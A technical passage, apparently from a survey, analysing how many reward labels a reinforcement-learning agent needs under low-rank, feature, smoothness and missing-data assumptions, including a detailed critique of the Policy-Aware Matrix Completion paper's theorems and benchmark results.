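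The factor μr comes from tables in which most labels in a row are useless. Divide the n states into r equal groups, and give each group its own n/(μr) actions. A state has non-zero rewards only for the actions of its group, and within each group the rewards form a rank-one block. The whole table has rank r and coherence μ. A label is informative about a state only if it falls in one of that state's n/(μr) block cells. If a share f of all cells has labels, a given state has no informative label with probability (1 − f)^(n/(μr)). For all n states to have one with probability 1 − δ, the share must satisfy

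−ln(1 − f) ≥ (μr/n) ln(n/(2δ)).

This is the exact form of Candès and Tao's bound, although their printed proof uses square blocks, which have only n/μ rows in total where the formula needs n. The taller blocks used here fix the proof. When the right-hand side is small, the total fn² is about μrn ln(n/(2δ)). For n = 1,000, r = 5 and a 95% chance of success, the requirement is as follows:

| Coherence μ | Labels needed | Share of the table |
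|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 369,000 | 36.9% |
| 50 | 900,000 | 90% |
| 200 | 999,900 | 99.99% |

At the maximum, μ = n/r = 200, each block is a single column, and the learner has to see every cell in it. The bound becomes n² − 2δn, or all but a hundred cells of the table. The rank is 5 in every row, so all the variation comes from coherence. These figures are numbers of labels, and the number of steps is again larger by a factor of 1/p.

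At μ = 1 the blocks are 200 × 200, and 80% of the table is zero. So a mostly zero reward may still be learnable if its non-zero entries are spread evenly over the states and actions.

### Choosing which cells to label

All of these requirements assume that cells are labeled at random. A learner that chooses which cells to label can avoid some of the requirements. Suppose only one of 1,000 states carries any reward, and each of the 1,000 actions earns a different nonzero reward there. Random labels cover that state no faster than the rest of the table, so the learner needs nearly every cell. A learner that chooses its cells can label one action in every state, find the state where the label isn't zero, and label the other 999 actions there. That takes 1,999 labels, exactly the number of free numbers.

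*On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* (Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2014) turns this idea into a general algorithm. Applied to a reward table, the algorithm keeps a list of fully labeled rows, one per state, and takes the remaining states one at a time. It labels the same m randomly chosen actions in each new state and checks whether those labels fit a linear combination of the rows on the list. If they do, it fills in the rest of the row by least squares. Otherwise, it labels every action in that state, adds the row to the list, and draws a new set of m actions. Each added row is linearly independent of those already on the list, so this happens at most r times, and the total is at most Sm + rA labels.

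The number m has to be of order μr log² r, where μ is now the coherence over actions only. The rewards can be concentrated in a few states. Krishnamurthy and Singh also prove that a method that gets its labels at random entries can't allow such concentration, since it would then have to see on the order of n² entries. *Tensor Deli* (2024) cites a sharper adaptive bound by Balcan and Zhang, of order μnr log(r/δ) + nr for a square table.

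The explicit constants are again too large to use. At rank 5, μ = 1 and 90% confidence, the formula requires about 9,800 actions in each state, but the table has only 1,000. Noisy labels also rule out testing for an exact fit, so in practice one sets a tolerance for what counts as fitting, as *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) describes.

Choosing entries adaptively doesn't help with a spike. In the spike's state, m random actions will probably all score zero, so the algorithm fills in the rest of the row with zeros. Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013) kept one of the two incoherence conditions because no adaptive method can identify a matrix with a single non-zero entry without observing every entry. A learner can therefore handle rewards concentrated in a few states or on a few actions, but not in a few cells.

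Chen and colleagues can complete any low-rank matrix because they let the probability of a label depend on the cell. If that probability is proportional to the leverage score of the state plus that of the action, on the order of rn log² n labels are enough for every matrix of rank r, whatever its coherence. *MC^2* (2016) notes that this reduces the number of labels by up to a factor of n/r compared with uniform sampling. Chen and colleagues also show that such a distribution is close to necessary for sampling rules that treat identical rows alike and identical columns alike.

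For a spike, only one state and one action have nonzero leverage scores, so the rule labels every cell in the spike's row and column and almost nothing else, about 2,000 cells in a 1,000 × 1,000 table. It needs so few labels because its probabilities are set using the leverage scores, which already reveal where the spike is. The learner doesn't know these scores, and to get them it would first have to find the spike.

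A learner can try to estimate the leverage scores. Chen and colleagues propose using part of the budget on uniformly random labels, computing approximate leverage scores from those, and placing the remaining labels accordingly. They tested this on the 500 × 500 tables of rank 5, with factors whose entries shrink as i^(−α) down the rows and columns, so a larger α means higher coherence. Up to α = 0.7, the two-phase method needed about as many labels as sampling with the true scores. Uniform sampling needed many more once α passed 0.6. Using two thirds of the budget in the first phase worked best, but reserving even 10% for the second improved the results markedly. They offer no proof for the general method, and they say it does badly when almost all the weight lies in a few entries, because the first phase will miss those entries.

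The two-phase method is useful for tables that are moderately uneven, as many reward tables may be. It also assumes that the agent can get a label for any cell it chooses. An agent that has to reach a cell and then wait for its supervisor to look has much less control over which labels it gets.

### Noisy labels and one exceptional cell

The recovery theorems above assume exact labels, and recovery either succeeds for the whole table or fails. An agent with noisy labels needs a bound on the error in each cell, because one badly overestimated reward can lead to a bad policy. Stojanovic and colleagues proved such a bound in 2023 for low-rank bandits, where the learner receives T noisy labels from uniformly random cells. For a roughly square table with moderate rank, coherence and condition number (the ratio κ = σ₁/σᵣ of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value), the worst error in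 any cell shrinks like √((S + A)/T), up to logarithmic factors. Estimating every cell to within η therefore takes on the order of (S + A)/η² labels, compared with SA/η² for a table without structure.

For less well-behaved tables, the theorem requires T to be at least of order μ²κ²r²(S + A), again up to logarithmic factors, where μ is the coherence as defined here. A spike in a 1,000 × 1,000 table has μ = 1,000, so the theorem requires about two billion labels for a table with a million cells.

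In their 2024 paper, Stojanovic and colleagues remove the coherence from the bound. Their algorithm estimates leverage scores first and then labels a few important rows and columns, as anchors. The guarantee depends instead on κ and on the spikiness α, which is the largest entry divided by the root-mean-square entry. Spikiness runs from 1 for a table whose entries all have the same size to √(SA) for a spike. The number of samples is of order

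κ⁴α²(S + A + α²)/ε²,

leaving aside logarithms and factors of 1/(1 − γ). They state it for value tables, but the estimation step would apply to a reward table too.

The requirement is still large for the table with one odd cell, which had the worst possible coherence. If the background is 1 and the odd cell is 2, the spikiness is only about 2, but the singular values are about 1,000 and 1, so κ is about 1,000 and κ⁴ is about a trillion. No better analysis could make the requirement small for this table, because the odd cell could be in any of a million positions, and finding it is the spike problem with 1 added to every reward.

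## Filling in rewards from data that a policy chose

The recovery theorems for low-rank tables assume either that the labelled cells are random or that the learner can choose them. An agent's labels come from the cells it visits under its policy, and most policies favour cells with high expected rewards. For example, an agent might visit 1,000 states equally often and have 10 actions in each, taking the action it currently thinks best 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. If a supervisor scores 5% of its steps, a cell the agent favours gets a label about every 22,000 steps, while any other cell gets one about every two million.

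Rewards are "missing not at random" when the gaps depend on the reward values or on the policy that gathered the data. Shihab and colleagues use the term for gaps that come from the policy, while Wei and colleagues use it only for gaps that depend on the value of the missing reward.

An agent that acts on its beliefs can turn the first problem into something like the second. Suppose the labels for some action are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true mean is zero. The agent tries the action once, then exactly once more if the first label is 1 and never again if it is −1. Half the time its average is −1, and otherwise it is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected average is −0.25. The agent therefore underestimates the action on average, and it no longer collects the labels that would correct the mistake.

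### Gaps that low rank cannot fill

If a reward table has rank one, with entries u(s)v(a), data from other states can't determine u(s) for a state with no labels. A policy leaves a state's row empty whenever it avoids that state or can't reach it.

Labels in every row and column are not enough either. Suppose the agent takes only actions 1 to 5 in the first 500 states and only actions 6 to 10 in the other 500, and gets an exact label for every cell it visits, so that it knows 5,000 of the 10,000 rewards. If we multiply u(s) by −1 in the first 500 states and v(a) by −1 for the first five actions, every labelled reward stays the same and all 5,000 unlabelled rewards change sign. Both tables have rank one and the same coherence. Labels for randomly chosen cells would almost certainly link the two groups of states long before covering half the table, but a policy that keeps to the same actions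 in each state may never link them.

To fill an empty row, the agent needs information from outside the table. A second supervisor might have scored the missing objects in another office. If the objects are worth the same in both offices, the two tables share the factor u, though each supervisor has a different v. Suppose the second supervisor's scores for paper are twice those for phones. The same must then be true of the first supervisor's scores, so the agent can fill in a row in which it has never seen a label. The agent can't use that empty row to check that the offices share u, but agreement on the rows that both supervisors scored would be some evidence that they do.

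### Inverse-propensity weighting

Inverse-propensity weighting is a standard correction for uneven sampling when every cell has some chance of a label. The propensity p(s,a) of a cell is the probability that it gets a label. To estimate the total reward over all cells, the method adds up the labelled rewards, each divided by its cell's propensity. A cell with reward R contributes R/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is R.

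Suppose one cell has reward 1 and propensity 0.9, and another has reward −1 and propensity 0.1. Their true average is zero. If the agent simply averages the labels it sees, the expected result, given that it sees at least one, is 0.88. With weights, the first label counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 and the second as −1/0.1 = −10. The agent divides the total by two, and there are four possible results:

| Labels seen | Probability | Weighted estimate |
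|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | −4.44 |
| First only | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Second only | 0.01 | −5 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0 |

The estimates average exactly zero, so the bias is gone. But the agent gets an estimate of 0.56 four times out of five and occasionally one far below any possible reward.

The variance of one cell's contribution is R²(1 − p)/p, which grows like 1/p as coverage shrinks. If we keep the first cell's propensity at 0.9 and lower the second's, the standard deviation of the estimate changes as follows:

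| Propensity of the second cell | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 |

When a cell's propensity is zero, the method has no label to weight, so the estimate omits the cell without warning. Every guarantee for the method therefore assumes positivity, meaning that every relevant cell has a propensity above zero.

A common way to reduce the variance is to cap the weights by treating any propensity below some limit as equal to that limit. With a propensity of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, the second label counts as −20 instead of −100. The standard deviation falls from 5.0 to 1.0, but the estimate now averages 0.4 instead of zero.

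### Rewards that hide themselves

These weights depend only on the cell, so they can't correct for missing rewards when the chance of seeing a reward depends on its value within the cell. Wei and colleagues give two examples. Patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip the questionnaire that would have recorded the change. In online marketing, a visit that ends without a purchase is easy to log, but a large purchase often involves a second device, which breaks the link to the advertisement.

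Suppose 10% of visits end in a purchase, worth a reward of 1, and the log captures only half of the purchases but all of the other visits. The average recorded reward is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, but the true average is 0.1. More data would only make the agent more confident in the wrong estimate. Dividing by the cell's propensity of 0.95 doesn't help, because it scales all the recorded rewards in the cell equally, so purchases remain underrepresented.

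Wei and colleagues use the next state s′, which the log records even when the reward is missing. They assume that, given the state s, the action a and the reward, the next state is independent of whether the reward was recorded. They then look for a "bridge function" b(s,a,s′) whose average, for any given reward, equals that reward.

In the marketing example, suppose 60% of buyers and 10% of non-buyers later open the product's support page. These shares can be estimated from the recorded visits, because recording depends only on the reward. The bridge takes one value, b₁, for visitors who open the page and another, b₀, for the rest, and has to satisfy

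0.6 b₁ + 0.4 b₀ = 1 and 0.1 b₁ + 0.9 b₀ = 0,

which gives b₁ = 1.8 and b₀ = −0.2. Over all visits, recorded or not, 15% of people open the page. The average of the bridge is 0.15 × 1.8 − 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.1, the correct answer.

The method requires the next state to carry information about the reward. For a finite problem, this means that the matrix of next-state probabilities, with one column for each possible reward, must have linearly independent columns. The desk robot doesn't meet this condition because, after it throws something away, a random new object appears regardless of what the supervisor thought of the action.

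Positivity is also stricter here, since every possible reward must have some chance of being recorded. This rules out a system that always deletes values beyond a cut-off, although the paper mentions such censoring among its motivations. To stop errors from compounding over time, Wei and colleagues also assume that the policy they evaluate grows closer to the one that produced the data. At step t, it may make no action more than 1 + a/t^α times as likely as the data-producing policy does, for some constants a and α > 1. With a = 1 and α = 2, that leaves a margin of 1% by the tenth step. The method is therefore best suited to judging small departures from current practice, and is of little use for actions that rarely appear in the log.

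### Exploring so that the gaps are random

An agent that controls its own exploration can avoid much of this by collecting data that look like a random sample. Nagaraj, Kowshik and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-User Reinforcement Learning with Low Rank Rewards*, show how to do this when U users share the same transitions but each have their own rewards. Their example is a streaming service, where watching a video about astrophysics may change what a person wants to watch next. The rewards at each step of the episode form a low-rank matrix with a row for each user and a column for each of the SA cells.

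Low rank here instead describes how users relate to each other, and it does not limit how complicated one user's own table of states and actions can be. If all users had the same rewards, the matrix would have rank one even if those rewards followed no pattern.

The algorithm starts with reward-free exploration, as studied by Jin and colleagues, using a randomly chosen user for each episode. It then assigns an artificial reward of 1 for reaching any cell that still needs labels, uses the exploration data to compute a policy for that reward, and runs the policy with random users. It counts the labels for each cell and updates the artificial reward as cells get enough labels.

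This works because the policy influences which cell the agent reaches, but a random draw determines which user's reward it sees there. The labels in each column therefore fall on random users, and the counters even out the number of labels across columns. This pattern is close to the uniform one that Recht's theorem requires, so nuclear-norm minimisation can complete the matrix. The algorithm enters a reward of zero for cells that no policy reaches with probability at least ε, since these cells hardly affect any user's return.

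Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of episodes is

S²AH²/ε² + μr(U + SA)H/ε,

where μ stands for the coherence terms and H is the length of an episode. Nagaraj and colleagues stress that with very many users the number of episodes per user grows only with the logarithm of SA. "Very many" is a demanding condition. Learning about one user alone takes about SAH²/ε² episodes, and the first term divided among U users drops below that only when there are more users than states.

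The first term comes from learning the transitions, which requires no labels. The second term gives the number of labels needed, which is much smaller than the number of entries in the matrix. With 10,000 users, 10,000 cells and rank 5, r(U + SA) is 100,000, or ten labels per user, while the matrix has 100 million entries. Coherence and logarithmic factors raise the label count. The total still grows with SA because someone has to label each column, and adding users only spreads that work across more people.

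The theorem assumes deterministic rewards and incoherence for the cells left after removing the hard-to-reach ones. Incoherence excludes a matrix in which all users care about a single cell. The learner must also be free to run any policy on any user. Nagaraj and colleagues extend the approach to rewards and transitions that are linear in d features, where the total grows as U + d instead of Ud², ignoring other factors. In this setting, they replace incoherence with a requirement that some policy can gather feature vectors pointing in all directions. They show that meeting this requirement can take a randomised policy even in simple MDPs, although a deterministic policy is always enough to maximise one known reward.

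The adaptive estimator that Stojanovic and colleagues published in 2024 avoids biased data because the policy doesn't choose the samples. It is part of LoRa-PI, an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the table of long-run values for its current policy and then improves the policy. LoRa-PI's bound for finding a near-optimal policy grows with S + A, as the estimator's does, but it also includes a factor of (1 − γ)⁻⁸, which is 100 million at γ = 0.9. The algorithm also requires a simulator that can start from any state and action, which an agent that has to move from state to state doesn't have.

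Data from a walking agent are also awkward because one visit affects where the next can be. Sampling is similarly restricted in labour markets, where constraints on who can be matched with whom make the observations dependent. *Match Made with Matrix Completion* (2026) develops a completion method for that setting and reports that its main step can also handle other forms of dependent sampling.

### Evaluating a policy where the log has no data

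Sometimes the agent can't explore and has only a log from an earlier policy. The usual guarantees for evaluating a new policy on such a log require the log to cover every cell the new policy visits. *Matrix Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2023) replaces this requirement with a condition that allows some of these cells to be missing from the log. The proof splits the evaluation error into one matrix-estimation error for each future time step and bounds each with Hölder's inequality.

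The idea is visible in a single step with unlimited data. Let q be the table of probabilities with which the new policy visits each cell, and E the table of estimation errors. The new policy's evaluation error is the inner product of q and E. On covered cells E is zero, so if g is any table that is zero outside the covered cells, the inner product of g and E is zero as well. We can therefore subtract g from q at no cost, which gives

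|error| ≤ ‖q − g‖ × ‖E‖\*,

where the first norm is the largest singular value and the second is the nuclear norm. If the true table and its estimate both have low rank, so does E, and its nuclear norm can't be very large. What remains is to choose a g that cancels as much of q as possible.

Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 table has rank 5, the log covers a random half of the cells, and the new policy visits all cells equally often. Let g put twice as much probability as q on each covered cell. Then the entries of q − g have equal size and random sign, so they largely cancel, and the largest singular value is only about 0.00006. If the estimate also has rank 5 and no entry is wrong by more than 1, the evaluation error is at most about 0.14. Without the low-rank assumption, the error could be 0.5, since every uncovered cell could be wrong by 1.

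If the new policy spends all its time in one cell whose state has no data, every choice of g is zero in that state's row. The largest singular value of q − g is then at least 1, which makes the bound useless. Scattered gaps are harmless on average, so the problem here is the empty row, which agrees with the rank-one argument about u(s).

With unlimited data, the bound in *Matrix Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank Structure* depends only on which cells the old policy could reach, not how often it reached them. With a finite log, the variance problem returns when visits are rare. Policy evaluation also averages over cells, so a small evaluation error does not imply that each cell's estimate is accurate enough for choosing actions.

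### How Policy-Aware Matrix Completion works

Policy-Aware Matrix Completion (PAMC) tries to fill in the table while the agent is still learning, using whatever data its own policy happens to produce. Shihab and colleagues model the reward table as

R = L + Z + E,

where L has rank at most r, Z is zero in most cells and E is random noise. The sparse part Z is meant to capture rare events that would spoil a purely low-rank fit, such as one disastrous action in an otherwise orderly table.

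The algorithm runs two loops. The inner loop starts with a batch of stored experience, estimates the propensity of each cell in it, and gives each labelled cell the weight

W(s,a) = 1/max(p(s,a), p₀),

where p₀ caps the weights. It then finds the tables L and Z that minimise

λ₁ × (weighted nuclear norm of L) + λ₂ × (weighted sum of the absolute entries of Z),

subject to the condition that L + Z fits the labels. Fit is measured by multiplying each labelled cell's error by W, squaring the results, adding them up, and requiring the root of the sum to stay within a tolerance. The completed table is R̂ = L̂ + Ẑ.

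PAMC uses the errors of the fit to build a confidence interval for each cell. If the interval is narrow, the agent uses the prediction R̂(s,a) as its reward. Otherwise, it receives an exploration bonus. The outer loop trains the policy on these rewards with a standard method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Completion is slow, so it runs only once every 5,000 to 10,000 steps.

For large problems, the algorithm learns a vector φ(s) for each state and a vector ψ(a) for each action instead of storing a table. It models the reward as φ(s)ᵀMψ(a), where M is a small low-rank matrix. It learns the vectors from the environment's transitions, not from rewards.

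The fit condition multiplies each error by W before squaring, so the squared error has weight 1/p². Since a cell gets a label with probability p, its average weight is 1/p, but the correction was meant to make it 1. In the two-cell example, the rarely seen cell would count nine times as much as the other. Weighting by √W would fix this. A second problem is that the weights have no effect if the labels are exact and the tolerance is zero, since every labelled cell must then fit perfectly.

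The other problem is that the published algorithm estimates the propensities "using a behavior policy estimate". A policy gives only the probability of an action in a given state, but the chance that a cell gets a label also depends on how often the agent reaches that state and how often the supervisor is watching. If the desk robot meets nine wrappers for every phone and picks among its three actions at random, its policy assigns each action a probability of one third in both states. The weights are therefore equal, even though wrapper cells get nine times as many labels.

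### Theorem 2 and the reward nobody has seen

Theorem 2 concerns the accuracy of the low-rank part. If L is incoherent and no propensity is below p₀, it claims

‖L̂ − L‖ ≤ C × ( σ√(r(S + A)/m) + z/√m ),

where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries, σ is the size of the noise, z is the sum of the absolute entries of Z in labelled cells, and C depends only on coherence, noise and p₀. The effective sample size m is the sum of 1/p(s,a) over the labelled cells.

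The agent acts on R̂, not on L̂, and the theorem gives no bound for Z in cells without labels. The algorithm can't estimate those entries because the fit condition includes only labelled cells. A non-zero entry of Z in an unlabelled cell would only add to the penalty, so the solution sets it to zero.

In the spike family, the spike can be placed in Z, with L zero everywhere. Until the agent happens to label the spike's cell, PAMC returns a table of zeros. Its error on L is zero, so Theorem 2 holds even though the agent has learned nothing about where the reward is. Once the agent finds the spike, z rises from zero to the spike's height and the bound gets worse.

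The sparse part therefore keeps rare rewards the agent has already seen from distorting the low-rank fit, but it doesn't help the agent predict the ones it hasn't seen. Those unseen rewards are the ones that matter in a game with few points.

A separate flaw is that the effective sample size, m, does not shrink on average when labels are rarer. Each cell adds 1/p to m with probability p, so the expected value of m is the number of cells, whatever p is. With 10,000 cells, p = 0.5 gives about 5,000 labels with weight 2, and p = 0.01 gives about 100 labels with weight 100. In both cases m is about 10,000, and the expression in brackets is the same apart from the term for Z. Any dependence on the number of labels would have to come from C, whose formula the paper does not give.

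The bound also cannot be right when every cell has a label. Consider a 1,000 × 1,000 table of rank 5 with σ = 1, p = 1 and no sparse part. The expression in brackets is √(10,000/1,000,000) = 0.1. Even a learner that knew the five column factors would have to estimate five numbers for each row, 5,000 in all, from noisy labels. By the standard theory of linear regression, its total squared error would average 5,000, so the norm of the error would be about 71. C would therefore have to be at least 700 and grow in proportion to the side of the table, which the theorem does not allow.

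The intended bound was probably on the root-mean-square error per cell, which is the norm divided by √(SA). That bound has the right size at p = 1. For smaller p, a sensible effective sample size is the one survey statisticians use, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. It equals the actual number of labels when the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. The paper refers readers to its appendix for the full proof of Theorem 2, but the appendix contains only the algorithm and a note on reproducibility.

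### From a completed table to a good policy

The regret bound in Theorem 3 lacks a necessary term for how much R̂ over-estimates rewards along the learned policy. The theorem bounds the regret of a policy trained on R̂ by a constant times the error of R̂, weighted by how often the best policy visits each cell, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. If a robot's only mistake is to predict a high score for throwing paper away, it has no error in the cells the best policy visits, but it still loses 3.75 in discounted return. Increasing the constant cannot correct the bound in this case because the weighted error is zero.

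The confidence gate could prevent the loss if it gave the paper cell a wide interval. That would have to be part of the theorem, which covers any policy trained on the completed reward.

Lemma 1 has the same gap. It is supposed to guarantee that the weighted estimator is consistent (it converges to the truth as data accumulate) if every cell that the best policy uses has a positive propensity, with an error that grows only as 1/√κ, where κ is the smallest of these propensities. A simple counterexample has one state and two actions. The agent always takes the first action, which scores 1, and never tries the second, which scores either 0 or 0.5. The first action is best in both cases, so κ is 1. Both reward tables have rank one and produce identical data, so no estimator can converge to the true table in both cases. An agent also can't check the lemma's condition without knowing the best policy,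 which is what it is trying to find.

Theorem 4 is the source of the claim that labels need not grow with the table. If the reward has rank k in features of dimensions d₁ and d₂, it requires on the order of

k(d₁ + d₂ + log SA)/ε²

labels for an error of ε. It doesn't mention incoherence or where the labels fall. Without such conditions it fails, at least if the error means the largest error in any cell. Give every state and every action its own feature, so that d₁ = S and d₂ = A. Every rank-one table then satisfies the assumption, including every spike, and the theorem promises to find a spike of fixed height with a number of labels proportional to S + A. The spike argument requires a number proportional to SA.

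A bound like this is plausible if the short feature vectors determine the reward, but PAMC learns its vectors from transitions alone. For the desk robot, throwing an object away and setting it aside have the same effect on what happens next, since both bring up a random new object. Vectors that encode only the dynamics may therefore be the same for both actions. If they are, the model must predict the same score for throwing a phone away as for setting it aside, however many labels it gets.

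### The benchmark results

Shihab and colleagues posted two versions of their paper in September 2025. The second tests PAMC on standard simulated tasks, with five runs per experiment. In the table below, the Atari scores are the reported averages across 26 games after ten million steps, where 1 corresponds to human performance. The DeepMind Control tasks involve moving simulated bodies, and the last rows measure how well a model predicts synthetic preferences.

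| Task | Method | Mean ± 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | DrQ-v2 | 1.25 ± 0.11 |
| Atari | PAMC | 1.42 ± 0.13 |
| Atari | PAMC with DrQ-v2 | 1.51 ± 0.12 |
| DeepMind Control | DreamerV3 | 820 ± 35 |
| DeepMind Control | PAMC | 895 ± 41 |
| Preferences | PrefPPO | 0.82 ± 0.04 |
| Preferences | PAMC | 0.89 ± 0.03 |

If the runs are independent, the Atari gain over DrQ-v2 is 0.17 ± 0.17, which is on the edge of what chance could explain. The gap to Agent57, which scored 1.38, is far smaller than the uncertainty. The gains on the other two benchmarks are clearer.

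The more serious doubt is whether these experiments involve missing rewards at all. The paper doesn't report how often rewards were hidden from the agent. Its algorithm stores a reward at every step and lets the policy train on the "original r for non-completion steps". Completion runs only once in several thousand steps, so if the algorithm is read literally, the agent uses its ordinary, fully visible rewards almost all the time. A direct test would hide rewards with a known probability and give every method the same labels. The paper does report that completion error grew in proportion to 1/√κ, but only in a plot without numbers.

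When Shihab and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm, the Atari score fell to 1.28 without the sparse component, 1.15 without the propensity weights, and 1.09 without the learned features, which suggests that each part contributes. The last two scores are below DrQ-v2's 1.25, so in those cases the gate did not prevent a worse reward model from reducing performance below that of a simpler method.

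To its credit, the paper reports one null result. PAMC did no better than DreamerV3 on Humanoid, a simulated walking task. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to a high-rank reward and say that the gate detected this and abstained. They give no score, measured rank or abstention rate for the task, so their explanation may be right but is untested.

The first version relied on an evaluation across 25 application domains and claimed a threefold gain in sample efficiency for 20% more computation, although its appendix gave the expected figure as 40%. It described fast simulation benchmarks as a small fraction of reinforcement learning's economic impact and suggested that standard exploration might suit them better. The second version's evidence comes almost entirely from such benchmarks, and it reports less than 12% extra computation. The first version also used a different algorithm. The one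 in its appendix fits the table by ordinary least squares without propensity weights, so it omits the correction that the method is named after.

The 2026 conference version, *What Reward Structure Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward RL?*, has the more modest subtitle "A Proof-of-Concept with Policy-Aware Matrix Completion". The conference's page has a lay summary but no abstract, and no full paper or public reviews of this version seem to be available. The summary claims a roughly twentyfold improvement on a hard exploration game with about 8% more computation, and repeats that the method is not used when the reward has no hidden pattern. It doesn't give the game, the competing method or any scores. In a game where most methods score close to zero, a twentyfold improvement can still be a low score. The summary doesn't mention whether the theorems have changed, so the objections to the 2025 proofs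 may or may not apply to the accepted version.

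## Other assumptions: known features, smoothness and sparsity

A low-rank table still has a separate row factor for every state, so the number of labels needed to learn it grows with S. Policy-Aware Matrix Completion uses features intended to avoid this growth. Features are numbers that describe a state or an action and that the agent has before it sees any reward. If the features are right, they are enough even without low rank. Other common assumptions are that similar cells have similar rewards (smoothness) and that most rewards are zero (sparsity). The spike family is a quick test for all of these assumptions, because the spike bound still holds under any assumption that allows all N spikes. The counts below are labels, not steps, unless stated otherwise.

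### Known features

Suppose every cell comes with d known numbers φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a), and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a).

The weights θ are unknown but the same in every cell, so each exact label gives one linear equation in the d weights. If the labelled cells have linearly independent feature vectors, d labels determine the whole table.

If the reward for each of the desk robot's three actions is a constant plus a weight for each of the 20 yes-or-no variables that is "yes", then d = 3 × 21 = 63. For each action, the supervisor can find the constant by scoring the state in which every variable is "no", and then the weights by scoring the 20 states in which exactly one variable is "yes". At ten seconds per label, these 63 labels take ten and a half minutes, compared with 364 days for all 3,145,728 cells.

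Those 63 cells are a poor choice if the labels are noisy. The prediction for the state in which every variable is "yes" is the sum of 20 labels minus 19 times the label for the constant. If each label has variance 1, the prediction has variance 20 + 19² = 381. A better choice for each action is the 21 cells whose feature vectors have the largest determinant. By Cramer's rule, every other cell's vector is then a combination of these with coefficients between −1 and 1, so no prediction has a variance above 21.

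With m labels in total, a classical theorem of experimental design (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) guarantees a way to spread them that brings the variance down to about d/m in every cell at once. To get every reward within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2d ln(2N/δ)/ε².

For the robot, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 235,000 labels. Without features, the same calculation gives about 12 billion. With features, the number of labels depends on the size of the table only through a logarithm, and in very large tables a term of order d can replace the logarithm.

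Known features help because they rule out most spikes. The tables that are linear in d features form a d-dimensional space, and the N spikes are linearly independent, so that space contains at most d of them. It contains exactly d when each feature marks a single cell, and the spike argument then shows that the learner needs on the order of d labels.

The saving depends on the choice of features. With one weight per variable, the robot can't represent a rule such as "throw paper away unless somebody is sitting at the desk". Adding a feature for every pair of variables fixes this but raises d from 63 to 633. Adding a feature for every combination of variables raises d to N and makes every table linear, including every spike. Someone therefore has to decide which combinations to leave out, and leaving one out means assuming something about rewards that nobody has seen yet.

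### Learning rewards from some trajectories and transitions from all

An agent with known features can also make good use of data without reward labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process*, study logs in which many trajectories have no rewards. Their application is multiple sclerosis treatment, where hospitals routinely record prescriptions but score disability only at some visits. In their data, 37% to 44% of the six-month periods had no score.

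In their model, the expected reward is g(θ·φ), where g is a known increasing function, such as the logistic curve, which turns any weighted sum into a probability. The transitions are linear in a possibly different set of known features. The value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value of what follows. The algorithm estimates these two parts separately, learning the rewards from only the labelled trajectories and the transitions from all of them. It then subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in each part, so that the policy avoids actions for which the log has little data.

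Let n be the number of labelled trajectories, M the number of all trajectories, and d_r and d_p the numbers of reward and transition features. The learned policy's loss over an episode of H steps is then at most of order

H √(d_r/(nρ)) + H² (d_p + d_r)/√(Mρ_p),

leaving out logarithms. The numbers ρ and ρ_p measure how well the log covers every direction in the two feature spaces. S and A don't appear. Unlabelled trajectories shrink only the transition term, so however many there are, the reward term stays where the n labelled ones leave it. The formula also looks more favourable than it is. The theorem requires feature vectors of length at most 1, which forces ρ to be at most of order 1/d_r, so the number of labelled trajectories it requires grows at least as d_r².

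To test the method, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 trajectories of eight steps with yes-or-no rewards, and 1,500 with rewards between 0 and 1. They hid all rewards in a random share of the trajectories and ran their algorithm with and without these unlabelled trajectories. On average over 100 repetitions, including them produced a better policy at every share tested, and helped most when labels were few. Both versions used the same rewards, so the gain must come from better estimates of the transitions.

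The simulation drew its rewards from the logistic model, using the same features that the algorithm received, so it could not test what happens when the features are wrong. It also hid rewards at random, whereas the theory for single missing scores lets the chance of seeing a score depend on the state and the treatment, but not on the score itself. That condition fails for Wei and colleagues' patients, who skip the questionnaire when their symptoms get worse.

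### Smoothness

Suppose k numbers between 0 and 1 describe each cell, and the distance between two cells is the largest difference in any of these numbers. A reward is Lipschitz with constant L if any two cells at distance r differ in reward by at most Lr. A cell with reward D is then at least D/L away from any cell with zero reward, which rules out a spike with zeros close around it.

A label now gives information about a whole neighbourhood. Every cell within ε/L of a labelled cell has a reward within ε of the label. In this distance, a ball of radius ε/L is a cube with sides of length 2ε/L, so about

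(L/2ε)ᵏ

balls cover the space. A learner that labels the centre of each ball and picks the highest label ends up within ε of the best reward. The number of cells is irrelevant and may even be infinite, but the number of labels grows exponentially with k. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1 it is 5ᵏ:

| Numbers describing a cell, k | Labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 95 trillion |

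No method avoids this growth, because a Lipschitz reward can still contain a wide spike. Consider a tent-shaped spike of height D whose sides slope down to zero at distance D/L. About (L/2D)ᵏ such spikes fit side by side. A reward with just one of them, in an unknown place, is the spike problem with N = (L/2D)ᵏ, which is again 5ᵏ for L = 1 and D = 0.1.

Smoothness helps the desk robot only a little. Suppose the distance between two states is the number of yes-or-no variables in which they differ, and changing one variable changes a score by at most 0.1. Each label then gives the scores of its own state and the 20 states next to it to within 0.1. Covering all 1,048,576 states this way takes at least 49,933 labels per action, or about 150,000 in total, which is 17 days of scoring. The linear reward needed 63 labels because distant states share its weights as well as neighbouring ones.

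### Sparsity

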